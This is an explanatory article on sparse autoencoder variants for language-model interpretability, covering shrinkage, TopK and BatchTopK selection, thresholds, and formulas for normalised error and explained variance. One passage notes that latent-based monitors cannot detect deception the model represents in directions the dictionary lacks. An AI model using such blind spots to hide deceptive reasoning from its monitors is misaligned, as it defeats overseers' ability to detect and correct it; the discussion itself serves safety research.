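# How well sparse autoencoder variants reconstruct language model activations

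## What a sparse autoencoder reconstructs and why the error matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2024) independently developed the method for language models at about the same time. The sum only approximates the original state, and reconstruction quality measures how closely. Researchers have since proposed many variants, including TopK and BatchTopK, usually arguing that the new variant reconstructs better than earlier ones.

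### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are fragments of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a word or part of a word, but it can be less than a single character. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, the Arabic letter ث is two tokens. A language model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

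In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these layers are either attention layers, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, or MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token's vector on its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its output to the vector. The vector is therefore a running total, called the residual stream, of the token's original embedding and the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a prediction of the next token.

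An activation x is the model's vector for one token at one layer. Most SAE work takes activations from the residual stream, though Bricken and colleagues took theirs from inside an MLP layer. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the residual stream vector as encoding everything the model has computed about the current token up to that layer. An ordinary SAE reconstructs each token's activation separately, but that activation still reflects the preceding text because attention layers have already brought in information from earlier tokens.

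### Why researchers want a sum of directions

The individual numbers in an activation mean little on their own. The residual stream has no special axes, because rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. An MLP layer does have special axes, its neurons, but most of them don't correspond to any single thing a person would recognise. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

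*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why directions look like a better unit. Suppose each property of the input that the model represents, called a "feature", has its own direction in activation space. An activation in which several features are present is then the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A well-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

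A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably represents far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits in more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Each feature then interferes slightly with the others, but the total interference stays low if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues showed this in toy networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when all five were often present, but stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when the features were rare.

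That evidence comes from toy networks, and the picture is still a hypothesis for real language models. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, cite work that found circular, multidimensional representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, which no single direction captures. But the search can find useful directions even if the hypothesis doesn't hold everywhere. In a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues recovered a direction for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that direction was active. No neuron matched the direction, and the one that correlated with it best was active on a mixture of non-English languages, so examining the neurons one by one would have missed it.

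### The encoder, the decoder and the code between them

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activation, written x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

If x has d numbers, z has m numbers, and m is normally much larger than d. The encoder matrix W_enc computes one score for each entry of z, the bias b_enc shifts the scores, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The variants differ mainly in σ and in how training keeps the code sparse. The decoder then multiplies each surviving entry of z by the matching column of W_dec, adds up the results and adds the constant vector b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, so x̂ is the weighted sum that the theory asks for. (Some implementations subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which leaves the structure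 unchanged.)

Each entry of z, with its direction, is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the SAE has learned and what the language model represents. The set of directions is the dictionary, and its size, m, is the number of latents. A latent is active on a token when its entry in z is greater than zero. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, so a low L0 means a sparse code.

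In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in March 2024. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all three had an L0 under 300. So in the largest SAE, a token activated on average fewer than one in 100,000 latents.

Many of those latents were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating on any input. Nobody can check every input, so Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest of the three SAEs, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves the "34 million" dictionary with around 12 million working latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the same test and found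 that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures, which made reconstruction substantially worse. The number of working latents can therefore be well below a dictionary's nominal size, and a variant can reconstruct badly simply because many of its latents died in training.

Given the dictionary, the encoder has to find the few latents whose directions add up to x. This means recovering a long vector from a short one, which is possible only because the long vector is mostly zeros. Even then, the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. An SAE's encoder instead approximates the solution in a single quick pass. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because a stronger search might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot use. But because the encoder is approximate, reconstruction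 error has more than one source. The dictionary may lack a direction that the activation needs, or the encoder may miss a direction that the dictionary contains or give it the wrong weight. Engels and colleagues found that a slower search at inference time, over the dictionary of an already trained SAE, explained more of the variance than the encoder's own choice did.

### Why sparsity and accuracy pull against each other

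A low L0 is useful because a person can go through a sum of twenty directions, whereas a sum of two thousand is hardly easier to follow than the raw activation. However, lowering L0 makes the reconstruction less accurate.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how using more active latents per token or a larger dictionary can reduce reconstruction error. Let the activation be (3, 1) and let the dictionary contain two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With one active latent, the best reconstruction is (3, 0), and the squared error is 1. With two active latents, the reconstruction is exact. Now add a third direction to the dictionary that points toward (3, 1). A single latent can then reconstruct the activation exactly, so the error at one active latent falls from 1 to 0 with no loss of sparsity.

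*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) states that, for an optimal dictionary of a given size, better reconstruction requires a less sparse code. Gao and colleagues describe two limiting cases. As the number of active latents approaches the activation's dimension d, reconstruction becomes trivial, because d independent directions can produce any d-dimensional vector. At the other extreme, an infinitely large dictionary could contain a latent pointing at every possible activation. One active latent per token would then reconstruct everything perfectly, but the dictionary would have no structure worth studying.

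An error figure therefore means little without the SAE's L0 and dictionary size, and two figures are comparable only if these match. If a new SAE has half the error of an old one, it may be better, or it may use twice as many latents per token, or it may have a dictionary sixteen times the size. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck and makes a low error easier to reach, so comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair. There is also no correct size to standardize on. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger SAEs contain some latents that smaller ones lack and others that closely resemble latents the smaller ones already have, and concluded that the choice of size is subjective.

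Researchers compare SAE variants using sparsity–reconstruction curves, which many papers call "frontiers". To plot one, they fix the dictionary size, train the same variant at several levels of sparsity, and plot the error of each trained SAE against its L0. Error normally falls as L0 rises. When two variants are plotted on the same axes, the vertical gap between their curves shows how much lower one variant's error is at equal sparsity. The horizontal gap shows how many fewer active latents it needs to reach equal error, which is sometimes more useful to know because someone would otherwise have to interpret those extra latents. If the curves cross, neither variant is better in general, but this can't be seen from results at a single L0.

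One can also fix L0 and vary the dictionary size. Bussmann and colleagues did both on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They tested 16, 32 and 64 active latents per token with a dictionary of 12,288 latents, and dictionaries ranging from 3,072 to 24,576 latents with 32 active per token.

### What rests on the error

The error is the vector x − x̂, the part of the activation x that the reconstruction x̂ leaves out. Anyone who studies a model through an SAE studies only x̂, so they miss anything in the error.

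How much reconstruction error matters depends on how the autoencoder is used. Bricken and colleagues list several uses for a good decomposition, such as monitoring a model for the activation of a particular latent, or changing its behaviour by changing the values of some latents. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that relate to security flaws in code, deception and dangerous content, which makes monitoring look attractive for safety. But a monitor built on latents can only detect things that have a latent. If the model represents a kind of deception in a direction that the dictionary lacks, the monitor won't detect it, and the latent activations won't show that anything is missing.

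Evidence suggests that the model uses much of the information an SAE omits. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level they would expect from a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

A larger dictionary only partly reduces the error. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes token by token and found that the large ones mostly do badly on the same tokens as the small ones. They also found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector, which they take as evidence that SAEs leave whole regions of the space largely unlearned. They call what SAEs omit "dark matter". Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the way error falls with size and got a substantially better fit when they included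 a constant term, which represents error that extra latents would not remove. If size alone can't eliminate the error, reducing it further depends partly on the SAE's design, so the choice between variants matters.

Someone choosing an SAE to train or download needs to know which variant has the lowest reconstruction error at equal sparsity and dictionary size, and how large the difference is, since a small improvement may not justify switching. They also need to know which text the error was measured on, because reported error is an average over tokens and can hide poor reconstruction of rare material. If one token in 770 is Arabic, for example, an SAE that reconstructed Arabic script badly would have only a slightly higher average error. Error also depends on a token's position in the text. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every passage because earlier work had found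 that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so the same SAE would have scored better with those tokens included.

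## How ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK choose the active latents

A latent's pre-activation is the score that the encoder computes for it before applying the function σ, which determines which latents are active and what values they take. In a ReLU SAE, the penalty that makes the code sparse also makes the values of the active latents too small. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs avoid this by selecting latents by rank and keeping their values unchanged. TopK ranks the latents separately for each token, while BatchTopK ranks them across a batch of tokens.

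### ReLU and the L1 penalty

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A latent in a ReLU SAE is therefore active whenever its pre-activation is positive, and nothing in the function limits how many latents that can be. The sparsity comes from training. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

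The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is a constant, λ, times the sum of the latents' values.

Researchers would rather penalise L0, the number of active latents, but ordinary training can't do this. Training adjusts each parameter according to how a slight change in it affects the loss, and a slight change in a latent's value almost never changes L0. It does change the L1 penalty, so researchers use L1 instead.

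The L1 penalty grows with the size of the latents' values as well as with the number of active latents, so it makes the values too small. This effect is usually called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent has a direction of length 1, and the activation contains that direction with strength a. If the latent takes the value z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = a − λ/2, which is λ/2 too small, or at z = 0 if a is below λ/2. In an example from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), a latent that should equal 1 settles at 1/2 when λ is 1. Wright and Sharkey (2024) worked this out for SAEs in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, but statisticians already knew the effect from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty.

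To look for shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey trained a ReLU SAE on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and compared the lengths of the reconstructions with those of the original activations. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the activations. Not all of this shortfall is shrinkage, however. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an imperfect SAE leaves something out, so its reconstructions are shorter on average even if it estimates every active latent without bias. They instead calculated the single factor that, multiplied by all the reconstructions, would minimise the squared error. For an SAE without shrinkage, the factor is 1. For their ReLU SAEs on a one-layer language model, the factor was above 1 and rose with λ.

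Shrinkage is easy to correct after training, but the correction doesn't make ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations as well as SAEs trained with other methods. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent an adjustable scale and retrained the scales and the decoder without the L1 penalty, which reduced the squared error by about 9%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and relearned only the values of its latents. This removed the shrinkage, but the SAE still reconstructed activations much less well than one trained with a different encoder from the start. They concluded that the L1 penalty also leads to worse encoder and decoder directions. Gao and colleagues kept each SAE's choice of active latents and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the original values in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, and using them closed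 only part of the gap between the two.

The L1 penalty can also be reduced without making the code any sparser. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged, and repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero. Bricken and colleagues therefore fixed the length of every decoder column at 1, which is the unit-norm constraint. For their ReLU SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues dropped the constraint and instead multiplied each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, so that rescaling no longer changed the penalty.

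λ doesn't directly set how many latents are active, so someone who wants an L0 of 32 has to pick a λ, train an SAE, measure its L0 and try again. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small at five values of λ between 0.0017 and 0.017. To compare encoders at an L0 of exactly 128, they had to interpolate between SAEs with a higher and a lower L0. A published error for a ReLU SAE at L0 = 128 may therefore be interpolated rather than measured on a trained SAE.

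L0 can also make a ReLU SAE look less sparse than it effectively is. Because ReLU has no cut-off above zero, many latents can be barely active. Each counts toward L0 as much as a strong one but contributes little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing these weak latents at inference time might close some of the gap between ReLU SAEs and their design. Gao and colleagues observe that training a ReLU SAE with a low λ and then cutting off its weakest latents sometimes works better than training with a λ high enough to reach the same L0.

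### TopK keeps the same number for every token

Gao and colleagues replaced ReLU and the penalty with a rule from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. For each token, the encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

TopK's training loss is just the reconstruction error. It includes no penalty on the activation values, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. L0 equals k by construction, unless some of the k largest pre-activations are negative, because Gao and colleagues' code sets those to zero too. They found that this almost never happens at reasonable values of k. The unit-norm constraint is optional, since there is no penalty that rescaling could reduce. They kept it because it slightly lowered the error.

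TopK needs a way to keep its latents alive. A latent outside the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no signal for improving it. If the latent never reaches the top k on any token, it stays dead. Gao and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which works as follows:

1. Flag the dead latents, usually with the 10-million-token test.
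2. Compute the error of the ordinary reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations on the token, usually 512 of them, and decode them into a vector ê.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss with a small weight, usually 1/32.

An auxiliary loss trains the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the working latents miss, until some of them are useful enough to enter the top k. It adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues also initialized each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

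TopK's main weakness is that it gives every token the same number of latents, regardless of how much the token's activation contains. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and wrote that it would be better to fix the average number of latents per token.

Because k is fixed, whether a latent is active also depends on the scores of the other latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that when a new latent becomes active in a TopK SAE, another must become inactive. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines latents that are active on a text but not on a paraphrase of it. In a TopK SAE, such a latent may still have a positive score on the paraphrase but fall outside the top k because other latents score higher. Its inactivity is then weak evidence that the paraphrase lacks the property the latent represents.

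### BatchTopK shares the latents across a batch

BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of tokens instead of a single token. For a batch of n tokens, Bussmann and colleagues pool the pre-activations of all the latents for all the tokens, keep the n × k largest and set the others to zero. The average number of active latents per token is therefore k, but an individual token can have more or fewer. In their experiments on GPT-2 Small, a batch of 4,096 tokens and a dictionary of 12,288 latents gave about 50 million pre-activations, of which the encoder kept 131,072 when k was 32. The loss is again the reconstruction error plus the AuxK term.

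Gao and colleagues observe that TopK without an encoder bias amounts to a separate pre-activation threshold for each token, set so that exactly k latents pass. BatchTopK uses one threshold for the whole batch. Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, describe the same difference in terms of constrained optimisation, where each constraint has a multiplier that measures how much relaxing it would improve the objective. TopK has a multiplier for every token, so the benefit of an extra latent varies between tokens, and one token may use its last latent for a tiny improvement while another goes without a latent that would help much more. BatchTopK has a single multiplier for all tokens.

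In one BatchTopK SAE trained by Bussmann and colleagues, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The distribution has a separate peak at the low end, which comes from the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that precedes the text. The marker is always the same and nothing comes before it, so its activation contains little information, but a TopK SAE would still use k latents on it.

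*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) criticises BatchTopK's ranking by size as an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but extreme values displace latents that are often active at moderate strength. It proposes filtering out the rare spikes before the selection. For reconstruction, though, favouring large values is usually sensible, because leaving out a large value tends to add more error than leaving out a small one. The objection matters more to someone who wants to interpret the latents and suspects that the moderately active ones are the most informative.

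### A worked example

A small example can separate the effect of shrinkage from that of a fixed k. Suppose there are two tokens and four latents whose directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Token A has pre-activations 5, 4, 2 and 0.5, and token B has 4, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose also that these are the exact strengths of the four directions in each activation. Leaving out a latent then adds the square of its pre-activation to the squared error, and the eight squares add up to 63.84. With k = 2, four of the eight pre-activations are kept across the two tokens.

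| Encoder | Code for token A | Code for token B | Squared error | Squared error ÷ 63.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 4, 1.5, 0, 0 | 4.59 | 0.072 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2.84 | 0.044 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty, λ = 3 | 3.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | 11.84 | 0.185 |

TopK keeps two latents for each token, so it keeps token B's activation of 1.5 and drops token A's activation of 2. BatchTopK keeps three latents for token A and one for token B. Compared with TopK, this lowers the error on token A by 2² = 4 and raises it on token B by 1.5² = 2.25, for a net reduction of 1.75.

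The L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 = 1.5 from every value and sets any negative result to zero. Token B's 1.5 falls to zero, so the four remaining latents are the same ones that BatchTopK selects, and the error from omitted latents is again 2.84. The other 9 comes from shrinkage, since each of the four latents is 1.5 too small and 4 × 1.5² = 9. Weak latents shrink proportionally more: the 5 loses 30% of its value, and the 2 loses 75%. Scaling up both reconstructions by the same factor therefore can't fully undo the shrinkage. The best factor, 1.54, leaves an error of 4.55.

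These numbers were chosen to separate shrinkage from rigid allocation and aren't typical of real SAEs. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't have orthonormal directions. When directions overlap, one latent can partly make up for the absence of another, and the largest pre-activations aren't necessarily the best ones to keep. The example also doesn't measure how well each method learns its dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues found lower error with BatchTopK than with TopK at equal k on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but the ratio in the table doesn't indicate how much lower.

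### The BatchTopK threshold at inference

Selecting latents across a batch is awkward after training, because a token's code depends on which other tokens are in the batch. In the example, token A's third latent would switch off if the other tokens had enough pre-activations above 2. *MetaSAEs* (2026) notes that this makes it impossible to collect reproducible statistics on which latents are active together.

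Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold at inference. They run the SAE on a number of batches, record the smallest positive value that survives in each batch, and average these minimums:

θ = E[min{z_ij : z_ij > 0}]

Here z_ij is the value of latent j on token i. At inference, the encoder sets every value below θ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, regardless of the other tokens in the batch. If the two tokens in the example were the only batch, θ would be 2.

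This has become the standard procedure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, includes it in the definition of BatchTopK. Implementations differ in which data they use to set the threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses statistics gathered during training, while *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses held-out batches. The latter reports thresholds from 0.741 to 0.787 for six SAEs with k = 32. A threshold set for one trained SAE can't be reused for another, even if both have the same k. *MetaSAEs* calibrates a separate threshold for each latent, so that the latent is active about as often as it was under the batch-wide ranking.

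With a fixed threshold, however, L0 stays close to k only if new text produces pre-activations with roughly the same distribution as the text used to set the threshold. If θ is 2, for example, a token with pre-activations 3, 2.5, 2.2 and 1 gets three active latents, while a token with pre-activations 1.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1 gets none. L0 will be well above k on text with mostly tokens like the first, and well below k on text with mostly tokens like the second.

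Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on web text and didn't measure how much L0 changes on other text. Comparing a BatchTopK SAE's error on prose and code requires measuring L0 on each, because k doesn't show whether the SAE used more latents on one of them. A TopK SAE doesn't have this problem because it uses k latents on any text.

The two encoders also respond differently to an L0 above the one they were trained for. When Gao and colleagues raised k in a trained TopK SAE, the error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially. Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold increased the error further at these higher values of L0. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports that BatchTopK SAEs kept improving as L0 rose from 128 to 512, beyond the largest k used in training. The paper suggests this is because BatchTopK assigns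 different numbers of latents to different tokens, so training already includes tokens with larger numbers of active latents. An upward drift in L0 is therefore unlikely to badly harm a BatchTopK SAE's reconstructions, but it can make them look better than they would at k.

### JumpReLU and Gated SAEs

Two other designs avoid shrinkage without ranking the latents. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the first, the JumpReLU SAE. JumpReLU sets a pre-activation to zero if it is below a threshold θ and leaves it unchanged otherwise. BatchTopK does the same at inference, but a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent during training. A ReLU SAE can also exclude weak pre-activations by lowering the encoder bias, but this lowers the strong ones by the same amount. The loss for a JumpReLU SAE is the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active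 latents, so it penalises L0 rather than the size of the values. In the two-token example, keeping a latent therefore lowers the loss if the square of its value exceeds λ. With λ = 3, the cut-off is about 1.73, which selects the same four latents as BatchTopK at their full values. However, a slight change in a threshold almost never changes the loss on a given token, so ordinary training can't adjust the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* uses straight-through estimators, which substitute an artificial slope whenever a pre-activation falls within a narrow window around the threshold. Averaged over many tokens, this approximates how the expected loss changes as the threshold moves. Narrowing the window reduces the bias of this estimate but makes it noisier.

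JumpReLU again requires a search over λ. To match k = 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues needed values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest avoiding this search by penalising the squared relative difference between L0 and a chosen target. JumpReLU takes more work to tune, but it gives each latent its own threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, suggest that this is one reason JumpReLU SAEs seem to handle a high L0 better than BatchTopK SAEs, since a single threshold can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes JumpReLU as possibly better than BatchTopK but warns that it "may be trickier to train".

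The second design, the Gated SAE, is slightly older and comes from much the same group at Google DeepMind. Its encoder computes two scores for each latent: a gate score that decides whether the latent is active, and another that sets its value if it is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty only to the positive gate scores, so it no longer pulls down the values used in the reconstruction. But the gate is a yes-or-no step, so the reconstruction error can't train it. They therefore add a third loss term, which trains the gate scores to reconstruct the activation by themselves through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy keeps the penalty from distorting the decoder's directions, and results got worse when they unfroze it. Decoding twice adds up to 50% to the compute for each training step. The two scores share the same encoder directions and differ only in scale and bias,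 so a Gated encoder is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder but is trained with a different loss. In the tests on the one-layer model, the reconstructions of Gated SAEs showed almost no shrinkage.

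## Computing normalised error and explained variance

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over tokens, means little by itself because it depends on the norm of the activations. Doubling every activation and its reconstruction would quadruple the squared error without making the reconstruction worse in relative terms. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the norm of residual stream activations in GPT-2 Small varies from layer to layer, and describes similar effects in LLaMA-2 and Gemma. Researchers therefore divide the squared error by that of a trivial reconstruction, called the baseline. Papers call the result normalised mean squared error (NMSE) whichever baseline they use.

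### Two baselines

One baseline reconstructs every activation as zero. Its squared error is the average squared length of the activations, which gives

NMSE against zero = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖²

where E is the average over tokens. The other baseline reconstructs every activation as the mean activation, μ = E[x]:

NMSE against the mean = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

Both scores are 0 when the reconstruction is perfect, 1 when its error is as large as the baseline's, and above 1 when its error is larger. Gao and colleagues use the second score, which divides by the error of "always predicting the mean activations".

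Explained variance is one minus the NMSE against the mean. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, define it as

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) calls explained variance R², as in regression. Some researchers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the same as the NMSE against the mean.

The two baselines are related by an identity:

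E‖x‖² = E‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ‖²

The NMSE against zero is never higher than the NMSE against the mean, and it is much lower when the activations share a large mean. If the mean accounts for half of the activations' average squared length, an SAE that scores 0.10 against zero scores 0.20 against the mean.

Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, posted figures online that show how large the effect can be in a real model. He grouped activations from Pythia-70m into 4,096 clusters and reconstructed each activation as the centre of its cluster. He first forgot to subtract the mean when calculating the variance, which amounts to using the zero baseline. Correcting this left the reconstructions unchanged but lowered the share of variance explained from 80.4% to 72.0% at layer 4 and from 88.9% to 85.7% at layer 3. The unexplained share at layer 4 therefore rose from 19.6% to 28.0%,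 which implies that the mean accounts for about 30% of the average squared length of the activations there. The same calculation gives about 22% at layer 3.

Heimersheim called this a minor correction, and for his purpose it was. It would matter more in a comparison of SAE variants, where the differences are often small. In *Priors in Time*, the explained variances of TopK and BatchTopK differ by at most 0.01. A reader also can't always tell which baseline a paper used. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, report NMSE for all their SAEs without giving a formula.

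### An example with two activations

Suppose a sample contains two activations, (11, 0) and (9, 0). Their mean is (10, 0), their average squared length is (121 + 81)/2 = 101, and their average squared distance from the mean is 1. One set of reconstructions predicts the mean, (10, 0), for both activations. Another predicts (6, 0) for the first and (4, 0) for the second.

| Measure | (10, 0) and (10, 0) | (6, 0) and (4, 0) |
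|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1 | 25 |
| NMSE against zero | 0.0099 | 0.248 |
| NMSE against the mean | 1 | 25 |
| Explained variance | 0 | −24 |
| Explained variance, average error removed | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 1 |

The first set of reconstructions has an error of less than 1% relative to predicting zero, but it doesn't distinguish between the activations, and its explained variance is 0. The second set reproduces the difference between the activations exactly but is 5 too low on both. Its mean squared error is 25 and the variance is 1, so its explained variance is 1 − 25/1 = −24.

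Cosine similarity, in the last row, is the cosine of the angle between an activation and its reconstruction:

cosine similarity = x · x̂ / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

Researchers compute cosine similarity for each token and average the results. Cosine similarity ignores length, so uniform shrinkage doesn't lower it. All the vectors in the example point in the same direction, so both sets score 1. A shared mean also raises cosine similarity, just as it improves the NMSE against zero. If all the activations at layer 4 of Pythia-70m had the same length, predicting their mean for every token would give an average cosine similarity of about 0.55.

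### Removing the average error

The fifth row of the table comes from another formula for explained variance:

1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

Here the variance of a vector is its average squared distance from its own mean, so Var(x) is the same as E‖x − μ‖². The numerator is different from before. Taking the variance of the error subtracts the average error first:

Var(x − x̂) = E‖x − x̂‖² − ‖E[x − x̂]‖²

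In the second set of reconstructions, the error is (5, 0) on both activations, so its variance is 0 and the score is 1, even though neither reconstruction is close to its activation. A researcher can end up using this formula by applying a software library's variance function to the errors. The score is never lower than the ordinary explained variance.

The two formulas should nearly agree for a complete SAE tested on text like its training data, because training can reduce the squared error by adjusting the decoder's constant vector, b_dec, until the average error is close to zero. They can differ substantially when the test text has a different mean activation from the training text, or when someone evaluates only part of a reconstruction.

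### Averaging before or after dividing

The formulas so far average the errors over all tokens, average the baseline over all tokens, and then divide. One can also divide for each token first and average the ratios afterwards:

per-token explained variance = 1 − E[‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖²]

Averaging each token's ratio of squared error to squared distance from the mean gives more weight to tokens whose activations are close to the mean. Suppose half the tokens in a sample have a squared distance of 100 and a squared error of 10, while the other half have a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The ratio of averages is 5.25/50.5, or 0.104, for an explained variance of 0.896. The average of the ratios is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, for an explained variance of 0.70. If an activation is almost equal to the mean, its ratio has a denominator near zero, so a few such tokens can dominate the score.

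Heimersheim found the per-token formula in SAELens, a library for training SAEs, and SAE Bench, a suite of evaluations for them. Their code summed over the coordinates of each activation, divided to get a ratio for each token, and averaged the ratios. He had earlier drawn a misleading conclusion by comparing his clustering scores, which were ratios of averages, with published SAE scores that used the per-token formula. Clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 appeared to match it. Since clustering describes each activation with a single cluster, this seemed to suggest that SAEs achieved very little. After he computed all the scores with the same formula and subtracted the mean, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, which was comparable to basic SAEs but lower than better ones, which often exceeded 90%.

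The choice of formula matters less when all the SAEs in a comparison are scored with the same one. Heimersheim plotted many SAEs under both formulas and found the unexplained fractions roughly proportional, so both gave much the same ranking. But the ratio differed between layers 3 and 4, which means no single factor converts one score to the other. He also contacted the SAE Bench developers about replacing the per-token formula or offering both, and expected SAELens to follow. Anyone reusing scores from either tool needs to know which formula its code used when they were computed.

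A third version calculates the unexplained fraction separately for each coordinate of the activation and averages the results. A coordinate that hardly varies then counts as much as one that varies a lot.

### A published NMSE of 4.03 with an explained variance of 0.64

*Priors in Time* introduces Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which reconstructs an activation as the sum of a predictive part, inferred from earlier tokens, and a sparse novel part for what is new. To see what each part contributes, the researchers also scored each one alone as a reconstruction of the whole activation. On stories, the novel part had an NMSE of 4.03 and an explained variance of 0.64, which at first seem incompatible.

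These explained variance and NMSE scores can't both come from the same squared error. An explained variance of 0.64 would mean a squared error of 0.36 times the variance. The NMSE would then be 0.36 if normalised by the variance, and lower if normalised by the mean squared activation. The published NMSE is about 11 times as high as 0.36.

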